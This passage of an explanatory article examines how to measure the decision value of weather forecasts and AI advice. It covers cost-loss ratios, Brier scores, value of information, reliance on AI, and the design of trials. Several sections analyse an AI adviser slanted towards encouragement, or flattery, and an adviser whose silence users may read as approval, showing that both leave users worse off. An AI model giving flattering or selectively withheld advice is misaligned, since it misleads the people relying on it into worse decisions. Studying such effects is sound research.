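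In Roulston and Smith's model, the share of people who act on a warning depends on the threshold, which is how probable an event must be before the forecaster issues a warning. If that share equals the threshold, so that a 60% threshold gets 60% of people to act, and if every forecast probability is equally common, the best threshold for very cheap protection is about 58%. The standard rule would put it close to zero. Britain's Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high by the standard rule. But Roulston and Smith assumed this response to false alarms rather than measuring it. For rare events and users with very little patience for false alarms, raising the threshold cut expected costs by less than 5% in their model. They would rather have forecasters publish probabilities and let users decide, which avoids guessing how patient users are.

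Even users who get good forecasts have to learn how far to rely on them. Millner (2009), in *What is the true value of forecasts?*, drops the assumption that users understand a forecast's record perfectly. In his model they learn by reinforcement, so their experience of using the forecast affects whether they use it again. They get less than the standard relative value, and the shortfall is greatest at intermediate cost-loss ratios and with forecasts of intermediate skill. This makes sense because a mediocre forecast gives people mixed experiences to learn from. Olivetti and colleagues also penalise repeated false alarms for reducing trust. Both estimates come from models of behaviour, so only a study of actual users can show how much value they lose.

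### One score for many users

Relative value varies with the cost-loss ratio, which makes it awkward to use when choosing one forecast for a whole country. A common accuracy score is an average over users if their cost-loss ratios are spread evenly.

Suppose many growers would each lose 1 in a frost, and their heating costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. They all receive the same frost probability p, and each heats if p exceeds their heating cost. A grower's regret is their total cost from heating and frost damage, minus what that total would have been with perfect information.

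If the night freezes, growers with costs below p have heated, as they should have, and have no regret. Those with a cost α above p have lost 1 when they could have paid α, so their regret is 1 − α. Averaged over all the growers, that comes to

∫ from p to 1 of (1 − α) dα = (1 − p)²/2.

If the night stays mild, growers with costs below p have wasted α and the others have spent nothing. The average regret is

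∫ from 0 to p of α dα = p²/2.

If x is 1 when it freezes and 0 when it doesn't, both results equal (x − p)²/2, half the squared error of the probability. A forecast of 80% causes an average regret of 0.02 if the night freezes and 0.32 if it doesn't. The mean squared error over many forecasts is the Brier score, one of the most widely used measures of accuracy, so a lower Brier score means less regret for this imaginary population.

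Forecasters often rescale the Brier score as the Brier skill score, which is 0 for always forecasting the base rate and 1 for a perfect forecast. Palmer and Richardson describe this as the average relative value over all cost-loss ratios. More exactly, it is the growers' total saving divided by the most they could have saved. A plain average of relative values can differ considerably, because it gives growers with almost nothing to save the same weight as everyone else.

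Real users' cost-loss ratios are not spread evenly. Richardson collected published ratios of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting roads. This matters a great deal for rare events. ECMWF's five-day forecasts of heavy rain, which had a base rate of 0.02, had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, yet users with suitably low ratios could get about 60% of the value of perfect information.

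The mix of users can also change which forecast ranks first. Suppose a more cautious rival frost service warns on only six nights, and five of them freeze, so it misses five frosts and gives one false alarm. It is wrong on six nights out of 100, against eleven for the original service. If we score each warning as a probability of 1 and each night without a warning as 0, the rival's Brier score is 0.06 against 0.11, where lower is better. But following the rival would cost the grower with the $10 heater $310, compared with $270 for the original. The rival is better only for cost-loss ratios above about 0.27, and every ratio on Richardson's list is below that.

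Olivetti and colleagues found a similar difference between ECMWF's leading physics-based model and its AI model. In some southern European cities, the physics-based model predicted more damaging events and was better where protection was cheap. The AI model gave fewer false alarms and was better where protection was expensive.

One remedy is to weight the score by the distribution of cost-loss ratios among actual users. Laugesen and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Wilks on reducing relative value to a single number by assuming such a distribution. Measuring the distribution is better where possible. Rodwell, Hammond and colleagues (2021) asked people at a live science event how likely the weather had to be before they would act, and found that they wanted more certainty before going to the beach than before avoiding dangerous winds. ECMWF has proposed a "User Brier Score" that uses such answers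 as weights and reduces to the ordinary Brier score when users are evenly spread across cost-loss ratios.

### Patients and epidemics

Medicine has its own version of the method. In 2006, Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, which judges tests and prediction models by the treatment decisions they lead to. A doctor first states a threshold probability. One who would biopsy up to ten patients to find a single cancer has a threshold t of 10%, and nobody has to put a price on a cancer. The net benefit of a test is then

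true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t),

where n is the number of patients. At a threshold of 10%, each unnecessary biopsy counts a ninth as much as a cancer found. The analyst plots net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds and compares it with treating everyone and treating no one.

The two methods agree when their assumptions match. For the grower with the $10 heater, t is 0.2 and the net benefit of the warnings is 0.08 − 0.09 × 0.25, or 0.0575. Perfect information would have a net benefit of 0.1. Dividing 0.0575 by 0.1 gives 0.575, the same relative value as before. This division gives the relative value here because her best fixed policy is never to heat, which has a net benefit of zero.

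Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*, applied the meteorologists' version of the cost-loss method to epidemics. They used forecasts from the FluSight Challenge, in which research teams predict the American flu season for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In their set-up, a health agency decides early in the season whether to pay for more vaccination. A season counts as severe if flu-like illness peaks above 6.6% of outpatient visits.

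The usual score for these forecasts, a form of log score, rewards teams for giving high probability to a narrow range around the actual peak. A model named CU-BMA came second to last on this score but had the highest relative value, 0.47, averaged over cost-loss ratios from 0.05 to 0.95. The model with the best log score averaged −0.10. The log score depends on how close a forecast came to the peak, but this agency needs to know only whether the peak will pass 6.6%. The log score also treats equal overestimates and underestimates alike on average, but an agency that can prepare cheaply loses far more by underestimating.

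The new ranking is fragile, though, because it rests on seven forecasts and a single severe season, to which CU-BMA happened to give a 54.5% chance. It is also a plain average of relative values, so it gives a lot of weight to agencies with very low ratios, for which one missed season costs many times more than preparing. The baseline is questionable too, because it assumed a 32% chance of a severe season when only one of the seven was severe. With this baseline, an agency with a ratio of 0.2 would have prepared every year and spent 1.4 times the loss from the one severe season, so almost any forecast looks good by comparison.

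A health agency can prepare a little or a lot, but the cost-loss model assumes it either prepares fully or does nothing. Laugesen and colleagues tested how much this matters, using river flow forecasts in Australia's Murray–Darling Basin. For forecasts of the second week ahead, users with cost-loss ratios above 0.6 did better to ignore the forecast if they had only two options, but benefited from using it if they could adjust their spending to the expected flow.

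## Calculating what advice is worth with the value of information

The value of information extends the reasoning of the cost-loss method to decisions with any number of options and outcomes. It is the gain in expected payoff from seeing a signal, such as a test result, a forecast or an assistant's answer, before choosing. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) developed the idea for business problems such as how much data to collect before acting, and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) developed it further.

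Let a be an action, s the unknown state of the world, u(a, s) the payoff, and m the message the person receives. The value of the signal is

V = E over m of [ max over a of E(u(a, s) | m) ] − max over a of E(u(a, s)).

The first term is the expected payoff of the best action after each message the adviser might give, averaged according to how often each message comes. The second term is the expected payoff of the best action without any message. V can't be negative, because a person who understands the signal can always ignore it.

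Suppose the baker is now considering expanding her shop. She would gain $100,000 if the expansion succeeded and lose $60,000 if it failed, and she puts the chance of success at 0.4. Given this prior belief, she should expand, because her expected payoff is 0.4 × $100,000 − 0.6 × $60,000, or $4,000. With an adviser who was always right, she would expand only when the expansion was going to succeed, and her expected payoff would be 0.4 × $100,000, or $40,000. Perfect information is therefore worth the difference, $36,000. The lectures for the University of Illinois' *ECE 307* call such an adviser a clairvoyant. No real adviser can be worth more than the clairvoyant, so she can turn down a consultant who charges $40,000 without checking his record.

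If an adviser is right about 80% of good plans and 80% of bad ones, her expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.6 × 0.2 × 60 = 24.8, which is 20.8 more than without advice. If the adviser is slanted towards encouragement, and endorses 95% of good plans and 80% of bad ones, her expected payoff falls to 9.2 and the advice adds only 5.2.

| Adviser | Share of plans encouraged | Chance of success if encouraged | Chance of success if discouraged | Value added |
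|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40% | 100% | 0% | 36 |
| Right 80% of the time | 44% | 73% | 14% | 20.8 |
| Slanted | 86% | 44% | 14% | 5.2 |

She breaks even on expansion when the chance of success is 60/160, or 37.5%. Encouragement from the slanted adviser raises her estimate only from 40% to 44%, and she would have expanded anyway, so all of this adviser's value comes from discouragement. Its discouragement is as informative as the even-handed adviser's, but she hears it for 14% of plans instead of 56%.

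If the chance of success is 0.3 and she has no advice, she should not expand, because expanding would lose her 12 on average. The slanted adviser will probably still encourage her. If she mistakes it for the even-handed one, the encouragement raises her estimate to 63% and she expands. Following the slanted advice this way loses her 5.1 on average. If she knows about the slant, encouragement raises her estimate only to 34%, which is still below break-even, so she never expands and loses nothing. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gave some evidence that users discount flattery like this. At a 0.4 chance of success, she acts on the encouragement whether or not she discounts it.

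Treating V as the most she should pay for the advice also assumes that the cost of the advice and the payoff of the decision simply add up, as they do in the problems for which Raiffa and Schlaifer introduce the value of information. This assumption fails if paying the adviser would leave her too poor to survive a failed expansion.

### When one signal is better for every decision

The even-handed adviser is better than the slanted one for this expansion, and it would be at least as good for any other decision that depended on the same question. David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one signal is at least as useful as another for every decision and every prior belief exactly when the second can be made by adding noise to the first. The noise may depend on the first signal's message but, given that message, not on the truth.

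The slanted adviser fits this description. A messenger who hears the even-handed adviser's verdicts could match the slanted adviser's rates by passing on every encouraging verdict and changing three out of four discouraging ones, chosen at random, to encouragement. These changes only destroy information. Good plans would then receive encouragement 80% + ¾ × 20% = 95% of the time, and bad ones 20% + ¾ × 80% = 80%, the same rates as with the slanted adviser.

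Most pairs of advisers can't be ranked this way. For example, an adviser who encourages every good plan and 60% of bad ones adds 14.4 for the baker's expansion, less than the even-handed adviser's 20.8. But if failure cost only 10, the baker should expand even after the even-handed adviser discouraged her, so the even-handed adviser would add nothing. The other adviser would still add 2.4, because this adviser discourages only plans that would fail. Which adviser is better depends on the stakes, as it did with the frost warnings.

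Blackwell's theorem also assumes that users know how often the adviser gives each message in each possible situation, update their beliefs correctly and then choose the best action. For such users, the slanted adviser is at least as good as no adviser, because having no adviser gives them no information at all. The baker who takes the slanted advice at face value doesn't meet these assumptions, and he does worse than he would with no adviser, losing 5.1.

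### What advice could be worth and what users get

The formula gives the potential value of advice, which is the most an ideal user could gain from it. Decision value is the value that actual users realise through what they do with the advice, and it may be much lower or negative.

Potential value also depends on what the user already knows. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure what a signal adds to a person's own judgement. They compare the best expected payoff achievable from the person's unaided decisions alone with the best achievable from those decisions and the signal together. The method assumes that any information people use must show up in their decisions. It needs records of unaided decisions and outcomes, and a stated payoff. If people can't agree on the payoff, they propose checking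 whether one AI model beats another across a whole family of scoring rules, a practical version of Blackwell's comparison.

They applied the method to 5,524 people's judgements of whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions held about 65% of the total possible value, and people's unaided answers held about 15%. After people had seen the AI's predictions, their answers held about 30%, less than half the value of the predictions themselves. The total possible value is the most that could be extracted from the people's answers, the AI's predictions and seven hand-labelled features of each video combined. A richer description of the videos would lower all three percentages.

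The same team ran an experiment in which 421 people guessed house prices, first alone and then with one of two equally accurate AI models. One model used two features that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. Its potential to improve on people's guesses was more than twice as large as the other's (4.6 percentage points of error against 2.0), but the realised improvements were almost the same, at 6.2 and 6.0 points. The realised improvements exceed the potential ones because the potential is calculated from an idealised reading of people's first guesses, with any consistent errors already corrected. An explanation that highlighted where the model used information people tended to miss widened the gap to 6.9 against 5.3. The researchers built the difference between the models into the task, so the result is a proof of concept. *ComplLLM* (2026) uses the same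 measure to fine-tune language models to point out useful signals in text that decision-makers have overlooked.

### Relying too much, or in the wrong places

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) judge people's reliance on AI by its expected payoff. They split any shortfall into the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little and the loss from failing to tell its good advice from its bad. Researchers often define appropriate reliance as accepting the AI's correct recommendations and rejecting its wrong ones, which judges people by outcomes they couldn't have known.

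Suppose the owner of a chain of bakeries and an AI assistant disagree about 100 proposed expansions, and each correct decision scores one point. The assistant is right about 60 of them. In 50 cases the neighbourhood has good sales records, and there the assistant is right 45 times. In the other 50 it is right only 15 times. The framework compares four scores:

- The baseline is 60, which she gets by always following whichever of the two is better overall, here the assistant.
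- The benchmark is 80, which she gets by following the assistant where records are good (45 right) and herself elsewhere (35 right).
- She actually follows the assistant 70 times. The best score possible with 70 acceptances is 72, because 20 of them have to go to cases where she is usually right.
- Her actual score is 60, because she accepts the advice in 40 of the cases with good records and 30 of the others.

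She could gain at most 20 points over the baseline. She loses 80 − 72 = 8 of them by relying on the assistant too often, a reliance loss of 8/20 = 0.4. She loses the other 72 − 60 = 12 by accepting its advice in the wrong cases, a discrimination loss of 12/20 = 0.6. As a result, she scores the same as if she had always followed the assistant. Telling her to trust the assistant less would address only the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two.

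Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people accepted too many of its answers, but nearly all of the loss came from accepting the wrong ones. In an experiment on predicting re-arrest, people who made their own prediction first had a smaller reliance loss than people who saw the AI's prediction immediately, though their discrimination loss was slightly larger.

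The framework stops being informative in the third experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal chooser did only slightly better than someone who always followed the AI, so no interface could have produced much of a gain. Dividing by a maximum gain that close to zero also makes both losses look enormous.

The framework assumes that people form their own view, consult the AI and then pick one of the two answers. Someone who instead averages two sales forecasts may do better than the benchmark, which only allows a choice between them. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every case is different. If the analyst treats each case as unique, the ideal chooser effectively sees the outcome in advance and the benchmark comes out too high. Grouping similar cases gives a figure that is too low. Guo and colleagues used the high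 estimate and checked that their conclusions held with the low one.

### Information the user already has

One reason people misuse advice is that they count the same evidence twice. If the baker and her assistant have both read the same market report, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model this. They first prove that, for squared error and some related measures of loss,

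realised gain = marginal value of the AI's information − cost of misusing it.

The marginal value of advice is what an ideal user would gain by adding it to what she already knows. It can be far larger than the value of the advice alone. In one medical example, one patient in a thousand has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases while wrongly flagging 1% of healthy patients. A flag from either one, considered alone, means only a 6.5% chance of disease. That is too low to justify a risky treatment, so either opinion may be worth nothing by itself. Two independent flags raise the chance to 83%.

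Independence matters a great deal there. To study what happens without it, Amin and colleagues suppose that the person and the AI each average some facts from a common pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's facts that the person already has. The person knows how precise each estimate is, but treats them as independent. Let p, h and a be the precision (one divided by the variance) of her prior belief, her own facts and the AI's estimate, and let T be their sum. Her expected squared error is then

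1/T + 2λa/T².

The first term is the error she thinks she has, and the second is what overlap adds.

Suppose the baker is estimating sales at the expanded shop. Her expected squared error would be 1 if she knew no facts about it, and is 0.5 with the six equally informative facts she has. The table applies the model to three assistants. The baker already knows two-thirds of each assistant's facts.

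| Assistant's facts (already known to her) | Assistant alone | Both, combined correctly | Both, counted as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (2) | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| 6 (4) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 9 (6) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The weakest assistant makes her slightly worse than she was at 0.50, even though it knows something she doesn't. The middle one helps her. The strongest also improves on her own estimate, but she would do better to adopt its estimate outright. When she already knows less than half of the assistant's facts, its advice always helps her, even if she counts evidence twice. If she knows more than half, only a sufficiently precise assistant helps. If she knows more than three-quarters, then given what she knows here, the two together can't beat both of them separately at any level of precision.

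The assistant could avoid some of this by listing its facts along with its estimate. She could then add the weakest assistant's one new fact to her own six, and her error would fall to 0.46, which is lower than if she correctly combined the two estimates.

Amin and colleagues conclude that a good enough AI will eventually do better alone than with a human who uses it badly. This holds only if the human doesn't learn, because in their model a person who combines the estimates correctly never does worse than the AI alone. They also treat overlap as fixed while the AI improves, which requires the AI to keep drawing at random from the same pool of facts. A new source of data, such as live footfall counts, would change the overlap. The model also measures squared error, whereas a yes-or-no decision depends only on which side of a threshold the estimate falls. If both estimates put the baker's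 chance of success far above her 37.5% threshold, counting the same evidence twice doesn't change her decision.

### Advice that ends the search

The analysis so far has assumed that the user's information is fixed. *Does AI Help or Harm?* models advice that can discourage the user from checking further, and shows how much this can lower the quality of decisions even when the user interprets the advice perfectly.

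In its central example, a treatment has a payoff of 3 for severe patients (10% of the total), 1 for mild patients (30%) and −3 for the rest (60%). Without AI, a doctor buys tests costing 0.24 per patient on average and makes decisions worth 0.36, for a net payoff of 0.12. An AI then flags all the severe patients and nobody else. The doctor treats them and sends the others home without testing, because treatment would harm two-thirds of the others and further tests aren't worth their cost. The decisions are now worth 0.30, which is 17.6% less, because mild patients whom the tests would have found go untreated. The net payoff still rises to 0.30, since there are no tests to pay for. If the doctor does the testing and the patients live with the result, the AI leaves the doctor better off and the patients worse off.

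Making the advice more informative in Blackwell's sense can make decisions worse before it makes them better. If doctors start with no advice and a growing share of them see the AI's flag, average decision quality falls. If a full diagnosis then replaces the flag in more and more cases, quality rises to the maximum. Making advice easier to interpret can also lower quality, because people then use it instead of checking.

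According to the paper's theorems, none of this can happen when there are only two possible states, such as success and failure, provided that the person can buy any amount of checking at a price that depends on how much uncertainty it is expected to remove. The lease example had only two states, but the pedestrian count cost the same however sure the baker already was, and advice worsened her choice by leading her to skip it. Many real checks, like a survey or a lawyer's opinion, are priced like the count, so the two-state guarantee probably covers fewer decisions than it seems to.

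### Advisers that know when to stay silent

An adviser can try to withhold advice that would make people's decisions worse. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tested this with 1,096 online workers, who each estimated how likely 50 criminal defendants were to break the terms of their release before trial. After a participant made a first estimate, a model trained on earlier participants' predictions predicted whether an algorithm's estimate was likely to be closer to the truth than the participant's. Participants saw the algorithm's estimate only if so, which happened in 37% of cases. The model's predictions were correct 74% of the time.

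| Advice shown | Average score (1 minus squared error) |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 |
| Always, after the first estimate | 0.770 |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 |
| Exactly when it was more accurate | 0.825 |

The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. Selective advice therefore brought people close to the algorithm on this measure, and slightly past it when the score used plain instead of squared error. People also moved 81% of the way towards selective advice, but only 32% of the way towards advice that always came.

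It is less certain whether the selective adviser had more decision value. If a predicted risk above 30% counts as a warning, people with selective advice wrongly flagged 23% of the defendants who kept to the terms of their release, compared with 38% for people who always saw the advice. But they missed 51% of those who broke the terms, compared with 42% for people who always saw it. A court could prefer either system, depending on how it weighed the two errors. The participants weren't judges, and the outcomes came only from defendants whom judges had released.

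Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, add two things to the adviser's calculation: the effort of dealing with a contradiction, and the chance that the user will accept it. In their model the adviser should contradict a user only when

chance of acceptance × expected improvement if accepted > cost of the disagreement.

Suppose the baker wants to expand and the assistant puts the chance of success at 0.2. Expanding would then lose her 28 on average, so persuading her not to is worth 28. If the time and worry of an argument are as bad for her as losing 10, the assistant should speak up if there is an even chance that she will listen (0.5 × 28 = 14), and stay silent if the chance is one in four (0.25 × 28 = 7).

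Wolczynski and colleagues tested selective advisers of this kind on data about heart disease, loans and staff turnover. In one setting, the simulated doctor diagnosed heart disease with 83% accuracy and an ordinary AI adviser with 78%. The ordinary adviser made the doctor's decisions worse even when disagreements carried no penalty, while the selective one improved them. Ordinary advisers also made decisions worse in some settings where they were more accurate than the human. But all the users were simulated, with rules for confidence and acceptance taken from earlier research. A real adviser would need records of each person's past decisions, confidence and response to advice, and those records would go out of date as the person learned.

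Under this rule, the assistant may calculate that a warning isn't worth giving to someone who is set on a bad plan, because she is the least likely to accept it. The calculation leaves out any effect that silence has on her decision. If the baker takes silence as approval, as people often took neutral replies in Cheng and colleagues' study, she may skip a check she would otherwise have made.

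## Designing a trial of advice: comparison group, outcome and sample size

A randomised trial measures how people respond to advice, which a value-of-information calculation has to assume. Researchers offer the advice to a randomly chosen group and later compare that group with everyone else in the trial. The two groups start out alike on average, so the average difference between them afterwards is the treatment effect. Whether that effect is also the decision value depends on what help the comparison group had and what the researchers measured.

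### What to compare the advice with

Suppose researchers are testing an assistant that advises bakers on leases. The simplest comparison group gets no help from the researchers, though its members can still ask a relative or use another chatbot. This is the right baseline for decision value because it matches what bakers would do without the assistant. Banning other help would probably produce a larger effect, but bakers can usually get such help when they make these decisions.

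If people who use the assistant do better than people who get no help, any decent information might have done the same. Giving the comparison group a printed guide to leases isolates what the conversation and the tailored answers add, and a trial with Kenyan business owners made a comparison of this kind. Comparing the assistant with a human adviser tests whether it could replace an accountant, but a finding of no difference could mean that both are useless. Comparing it with another assistant isolates a single feature, such as flattery, but can't show whether either assistant is better than no help. The group that decided alone in Conlon and Schwardmann's study was useful for this reason.

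Where the AI could make the decision itself, researchers can also compare the advised person with the AI acting alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) pooled earlier experiments and found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. Advice can therefore have positive decision value even when letting the AI decide would be better still. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that this result may be partly due to how researchers usually run these experiments, without showing people the correct answer after each case. That feedback can help people learn when to rely on the AI, but a trial should provide it only if participants would get it in ordinary use, and a baker who turns down a lease, for example, rarely learns how it would have turned out.

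### Who or what to assign

Assigning individuals is the cheapest option, but if an advised baker passes on what she heard to a baker in the comparison group, the difference between the groups shrinks and the trial understates the effect. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by assigning whole villages, as a trial of monsoon forecasts in the Indian state of Telangana did.

A trial that randomises whole villages needs more people than one that randomises individuals, because neighbours resemble each other and each extra person from the same village adds less information. *Power calculations*, a guide from J-PAL, a network of researchers who run trials of anti-poverty programmes, multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per village and ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between villages. With 50 people per village and a ρ of only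 0.07, the trial needs 4.43 times as many people.

Researchers can also assign advice case by case, so that the same person decides some cases with it and others without. This suits judges or doctors, who decide many similar cases, and it keeps differences between people out of the comparison. But a doctor may apply what she learns from the advice in one case to a later case where she has none. Her unadvised decisions then improve, and the advice looks less valuable than it is.

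### Offering advice and following it

Suppose half of the bakers who are offered the assistant use it, nobody in the comparison group does, and the offer raises average profits by $2,000. If the offer did nothing for the bakers who ignored it, the average gain among users was $4,000. Researchers calculate this gain by dividing the effect of the offer by the difference in the share of bakers using the assistant between the two groups. A government deciding whether to offer the assistant to everyone needs the $2,000 figure. The $4,000 figure is more useful to a baker deciding whether to use it, provided she resembles the bakers who did.

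Neither figure measures the effect of following the advice. Comparing bakers who followed it with bakers who rejected it wouldn't measure that effect either, because some followed advice to do what they had already planned, and others rejected advice they knew was wrong. Someone who doubts the assistant's answer and calls a lawyer has used the advice without following it, and any resulting gain or loss is part of the advice's decision value.

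### Beliefs, choices, results and welfare

A change in belief is the quickest outcome to measure. Researchers can ask each baker, before and after the advice, how likely she thinks the street is to be busy. But even a large change in belief may not change her decision, as with the baker whose break clause made signing the best option whatever she heard.

The next outcome is a changed choice, which here means whether she signs. Realised results, such as profit after a year, reflect everything the advice led her to do, but also roadworks, illness and a rival opening next door. Overall welfare is broader still, because a baker who earns $5,000 more by giving up her weekends may not be better off, and her choice may leave someone else worse off.

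Each step brings the measure closer to what matters but usually adds noise. In the World Bank's *My practical tips for designing and analyzing powerful experiments*, the economist David McKenzie notes that the same trial can be likely to detect an effect on one outcome and unlikely to detect an effect on another. He suggests measuring outcomes close to the intervention. For advice, those are beliefs and choices, but researchers then have to show that the changed choices are better.

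### When a changed choice shows that a forecast has value

Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, propose a way to judge whether a weather forecast is useful without knowing each farmer's payoffs. They developed it for a forecast of the monsoon's start, which an Indian government programme sent to farmers in 2025. In their model, each farmer chooses an action, such as a planting date, and the payoff depends on the action and the weather. The forecaster knows more about the weather, but only the farmer knows her own payoffs, which depend on things like her soil, savings and access to irrigation. A forecast is useful if it leaves no farmer worse off in expectation and at least one better off.

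Their first result extends the frost example to any number of options and outcomes. It shows that farmers do at least as well with calibrated probabilities as with a yes-or-no forecast made from those probabilities. A family that lives off its crop may find a 30% chance that the first rains will stop again too risky, while a family with a salary may accept it. According to the companion paper, *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026), farmers also prefer probabilities, so user approval and decision value agree here.

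The second result is that a forecast can be worse than nothing for farmers who take it at face value, if it omits what they already know. These farmers assume the forecaster has already included what everyone knows. Others combine the forecast correctly with their own knowledge, so any new information helps them. In one region at about 18°N, the historical record gives a 9% chance that the monsoon will start in the week after June 26, mainly because it has usually started by then. A farmer who can see that it hasn't started should put the chance at 42%. If she replaced her own estimate with a forecast of 9%, she would know less than before.

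The baseline should include the same knowledge. One week ahead, the team's final forecast improved on the Brier score of the historical record by about 25%, but it improved on the score of the record updated for the absence of rain by only about 15%. At longer range, the AI weather models alone did not reliably beat the updated record, so the team combined the models with that record. The team concedes that no forecaster can include every farmer's private knowledge, so the guarantee is approximate.

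Suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance of a flood, and every farmer who receives it spends $10 on protection that would prevent a $50 loss. The expected gain per farmer is 0.8 × $50 − $10, or $30. A trial in that season would find a gain of $40 if the flood comes and a loss of $10 if it doesn't. Adding farmers would make that result more precise but no closer to $30, because they all either face the flood or escape it together. To estimate the expected gain, researchers have to repeat the trial across many seasons and regions.

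Profits can be a misleading measure even after many seasons if farmers dislike risk. In an example from Aitken and colleagues, a farmer earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought. With insurance, she earns 81 in a normal year and 16 in a drought. Her utility is the square root of her income. Droughts come one year in ten, and without a forecast she is better off uninsured. She then gets a forecast that rules out drought in 80% of years and gives a 50% chance of drought in the other 20%.

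| | Average income | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Never insure | 90 | 9.0 |
| Always insure | 74.5 | 8.5 |
| Insure when the forecast gives a 50% chance | 89.7 | 9.3 |

The forecast lowers her average income by 0.3, but she values it as much as a rise in guaranteed income from 81 to about 86.5. Researchers who measured only income in a trial would conclude that the forecast had harmed her.

Measuring choices avoids both problems. If a farmer understands a calibrated forecast and switches because of it, the new option must have a higher expected payoff for her, given that forecast. If she doesn't switch, she loses nothing, so her average gain over all the forecasts she might receive is positive. Other farmers may not switch this year but would after a different forecast, so the expected number who change a decision after one forecast is a lower bound on the number who benefit. Researchers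 don't need to know which choice was best for anyone. If they can observe every relevant choice, they are also at least as likely to detect an effect as they would be by measuring payoffs, because payoffs reflect the same choices with added noise.

This method counts the farmers who gain but doesn't measure how much they gain, so it can show that decision value is positive without estimating it. It can also miss farmers whose changes offset each other. If the forecast leads a hundred to plant earlier and a hundred others to plant later, the average planting date may not change.

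### Why a changed choice is not enough for an assistant

The argument depends on people understanding the advice correctly. Consider the baker with a 0.3 chance of a successful expansion and the slanted adviser, which encouraged 95% of good plans and 80% of bad ones. Suppose 1,000 such bakers consult the adviser and take its encouragement at face value, while another 1,000 decide alone. About 845 of the first group expand, and nobody in the second group does. The first group ends up worse off by an average of $5,100, yet by the standard that Aitken and colleagues apply to forecasts, at least 845 bakers have benefited.

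Persuasive advice can lead people to change their choices without making them better off, and a record of those choices won't show whether this happened. Aitken and colleagues could check their forecast probabilities against decades of rainfall records, and they used focus groups to make the messages easier to understand. But an assistant that tells a baker her plan is promising has seldom stated a probability, and there is no archive of similar plans to test it against.

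Researchers can still check part of the condition by asking people what they believed after the advice. If bakers who heard encouragement expect to succeed far more often than encouraged plans actually do, their changed choices are a warning sign. A trial of an assistant also needs an independent measure of whether the choices were good, such as realised results, performance on tasks with a correct answer, or a stated payoff that researchers apply to the facts available at the time.

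### How many people a trial needs

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. By convention, researchers aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of announcing an effect when there is none. To meet both targets, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the estimate. An estimate counts as significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and a further 0.84 ensures that it gets there 80% of the time. With n people in each of two groups and an effect of d standard deviations, the standard error is √(2/n), so

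n = 2 × 2.8² / d² = 15.68 / d².

Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD requires 392 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, a quarter of the size, requires 16 times as many, or 6,272 per group. If bakers' annual profits have an SD of $30,000, those effects are worth $6,000 and $1,500 a year. Many people would be glad of advice worth $1,500 a year, but a trial needs 12,544 bakers across the two groups to detect that effect reliably.

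These numbers depend on the earlier design choices. If only half of the people offered the assistant use it, and it improves their results by 0.2 SD, the effect of the offer is 0.1 SD and each group needs 1,568 people. Assigning whole villages of 50 people, with a ρ of 0.07, raises the required group size from 392 to about 1,740 people, or 35 villages. Comparing two assistants usually requires far more people than comparing one with nothing, because the difference between them is likely to be smaller. Where advice is expensive, J-PAL recommends a larger comparison group. If an advised person costs nine times as much as an unadvised one, the most informative split for a given budget is one advised person to three unadvised.

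Baseline data, which measure the same outcome before the advice, can greatly reduce the required sample when the outcome is stable. If the measurements before and after have a correlation of r, adjusting for the baseline multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². Repeated follow-ups help when the outcome fluctuates. With k follow-ups and the same correlation r between any two measurements, averaging the follow-ups multiplies the sample by (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, and also adjusting for a baseline subtracts r² from that factor. The table applies these formulas to an effect of 0.2 SD.

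| Data collected | People per group, r = 0.3 | People per group, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One follow-up | 392 | 392 |
| Baseline and one follow-up | 357 | 74 |
| Three follow-ups | 209 | 366 |
| Baseline and three follow-ups | 174 | 48 |

McKenzie's *Beyond baseline and follow-up* (2012) argues that noisy outcomes such as business profits and household incomes justify several follow-up surveys, while a single baseline and follow-up suits outcomes like test scores. On a fixed budget, it can even be best to skip the baseline and survey people twice after the intervention. In trials that assign groups, baseline data can reduce the number of sites needed. R-bloggers' *The design effect of a cluster randomized trial with baseline measurements* (2021) simulates a trial with 30 people per site and finds that it needs 64 sites without baseline data and 32 with it.

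More surveys don't solve the problem of shared luck, however. Three monthly surveys in a drought all measure the same drought.

### Good choices with bad outcomes

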